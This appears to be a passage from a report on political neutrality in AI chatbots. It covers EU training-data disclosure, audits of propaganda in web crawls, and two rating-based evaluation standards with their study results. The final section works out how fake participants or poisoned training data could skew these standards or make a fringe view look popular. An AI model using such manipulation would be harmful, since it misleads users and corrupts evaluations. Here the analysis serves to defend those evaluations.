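The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for the summary, intended as a minimum. The duty began in August 2025, but the EU could not enforce it until August 2026.

Few developers complied early. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. When enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gave the summaries mostly Cs for transparency and grades between C− and D for usefulness. The lab's later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The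 number of summaries has doubled since August, but the share of models that have one is still a little under two thirds. These counts are preliminary, since the lab may have missed some.

A good summary can show that a developer used a particular public corpus, which researchers can then search for campaign material. It can't show which pages the developer kept after filtering or how many people held the views in them. Developers can disclose less about licensed data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Blankvoort and colleagues warn that some developers may deliberately obscure information or comply in bad faith.

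Open crawls can be audited in detail. DFRLab counted Pravda pages in Common Crawl, and Waight and colleagues measured how much official wording was in CulturaX. Neither audit could establish what data a closed commercial model was trained on. Disclosure doesn't correct a majority signal, but without it outsiders can hardly tell whether the other remedies have worked. TildeOpen's filters, for example, are described in enough detail for outsiders to see that the filters delete subjects as well as sources.

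### Approval from opposing sides

Some researchers want to stop using the majority as the standard for answers to controversial questions. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes "maximum equal approval," under which a chatbot should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side consider fair to their view, with equal approval from both sides. The relative size of the sides doesn't matter, so a campaign can't change the standard just by making one side look larger.

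*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control. Participants stated their own position on four of the issues, read one AI response on each, and rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

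| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The researchers chose the best response on each issue in two steps. They first discarded any response if another was more popular with one side and at least as popular with the other. From those left, they chose the response with the smallest gap in popularity between the sides. The two-sided response won on 60% of the issues. Grok's default answers were almost equally popular with both sides, but they won on none, mostly because other responses were more popular with both.

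Approval fell only slightly, on average, when an answer also presented the other side. It fell much more on some subjects, by as much as 26 points among opponents of legal abortion. One participant rejected the premise: "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Participants also considered an answer that took their own side as fair as a balanced one, or slightly fairer, so asking only one side whether an answer is fair would be a poor test.

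Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups alike preserves the stronger group's advantage. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval helps small groups because it gives them as much weight as large ones. Members of a large majority may see this equal weighting as a fault. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposing views equally can make a weak position seem as credible as a strong one. The 2026 study avoided most of this problem because its questions were about values, so it doesn't show how the method would work on disputes about facts.

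Balanced approval also doesn't measure what most people think. An answer could satisfy both sides of the abortion debate and still misstate how many Americans are on each side.

### Coverage of reasonable views

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how many of the reasonable views on a question a model's answer represents. Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable.

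Researchers recruited 1,209 Americans and asked each of them three of 60 questions. Participants wrote down their views, voted on one another's statements and rated how well eight models' answers represented them. Software grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one view. An answer covered a view if that group gave it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

On average, individual models covered between 35% and 41% of the views, and all eight combined covered only 69%. Many opinions were therefore missing from all the answers.

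On gun control, the software found six views. An answer that covered only stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by the number of people who hold it, which gives 0.66. This version is closer to measuring how many people an answer represents, but it gives small groups less protection.

A model can cover many views and still be politically slanted. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most views on the political questions, although an earlier study ranked it the second most politically slanted model. Fisher and colleagues add that people disagree about which views are reasonable, and that covering them all makes answers long.

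### Whether fake participants could corrupt these standards

Publishing more web pages does not directly change either standard, because both rely on ratings from recruited people. A campaign would have to get fake participants into the study. In the balanced-approval study, each type of response received about 186 ratings per issue, or about 93 from each side if the sides were equal in size. Ten fake liberals who gave a two-sided response the lowest rating would reduce its liberal score from 0.69 to about 0.62, making it look tilted towards conservatives.

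Random assignment makes this harder. A participant had a one in 40 chance of rating the two-sided response on a given issue, so getting ten fake ratings of that response would take about 400 fake participants, or 5% of the enlarged sample. The study's participants came from Prolific, where Zhang and colleagues found that 6% of respondents failed at least one test for AI agents. Nothing suggests that those respondents were working together, but a coordinated group of that size could affect the results.

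The coverage benchmark is more vulnerable to fake participants because its groups are smaller. About 60 people answered each question, so a view held by 5% had about three supporters. Five fake participants who voted alike might form a seventh group on gun control. If they rated every answer as unrepresentative, the example's score would fall from 2/6 to 2/7. Random assignment helps here too, since it would take about 100 fake participants in the whole study to place five on one question.

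Fake participants could do more damage when researchers decide which views deserve a place. Stray acknowledges that an adversary might make a position look more popular than it is, perhaps by poisoning training data. For the 2026 study, the researchers chose the two sides of each issue by hand. They suggest that future studies could find the sides automatically by guaranteeing representation to any united group above a certain size. With five places, a group would need a fifth of the participants to be guaranteed one.

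A view that 2% of people hold could appear to have about 20% support if fakes made up 18% of the participants. Fakes would have to make up 49% for it to appear to be the majority view. A standard that gives every sizeable group a place can therefore be easier to manipulate than majority rule, at least for a campaign that only wants its view treated as respectable.

Replacing the human raters with models would keep out fake participants but bring back contaminated training data. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings to make their benchmark cheaper to run. The predicted ranking of the models correlated closely with the human one (0.88), but Gemini overestimated the share of views Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered on political questions, at 33% instead of 23%. Gemini's predictions depend on what it learned about the people it imitates, which propaganda may also have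 influenced.
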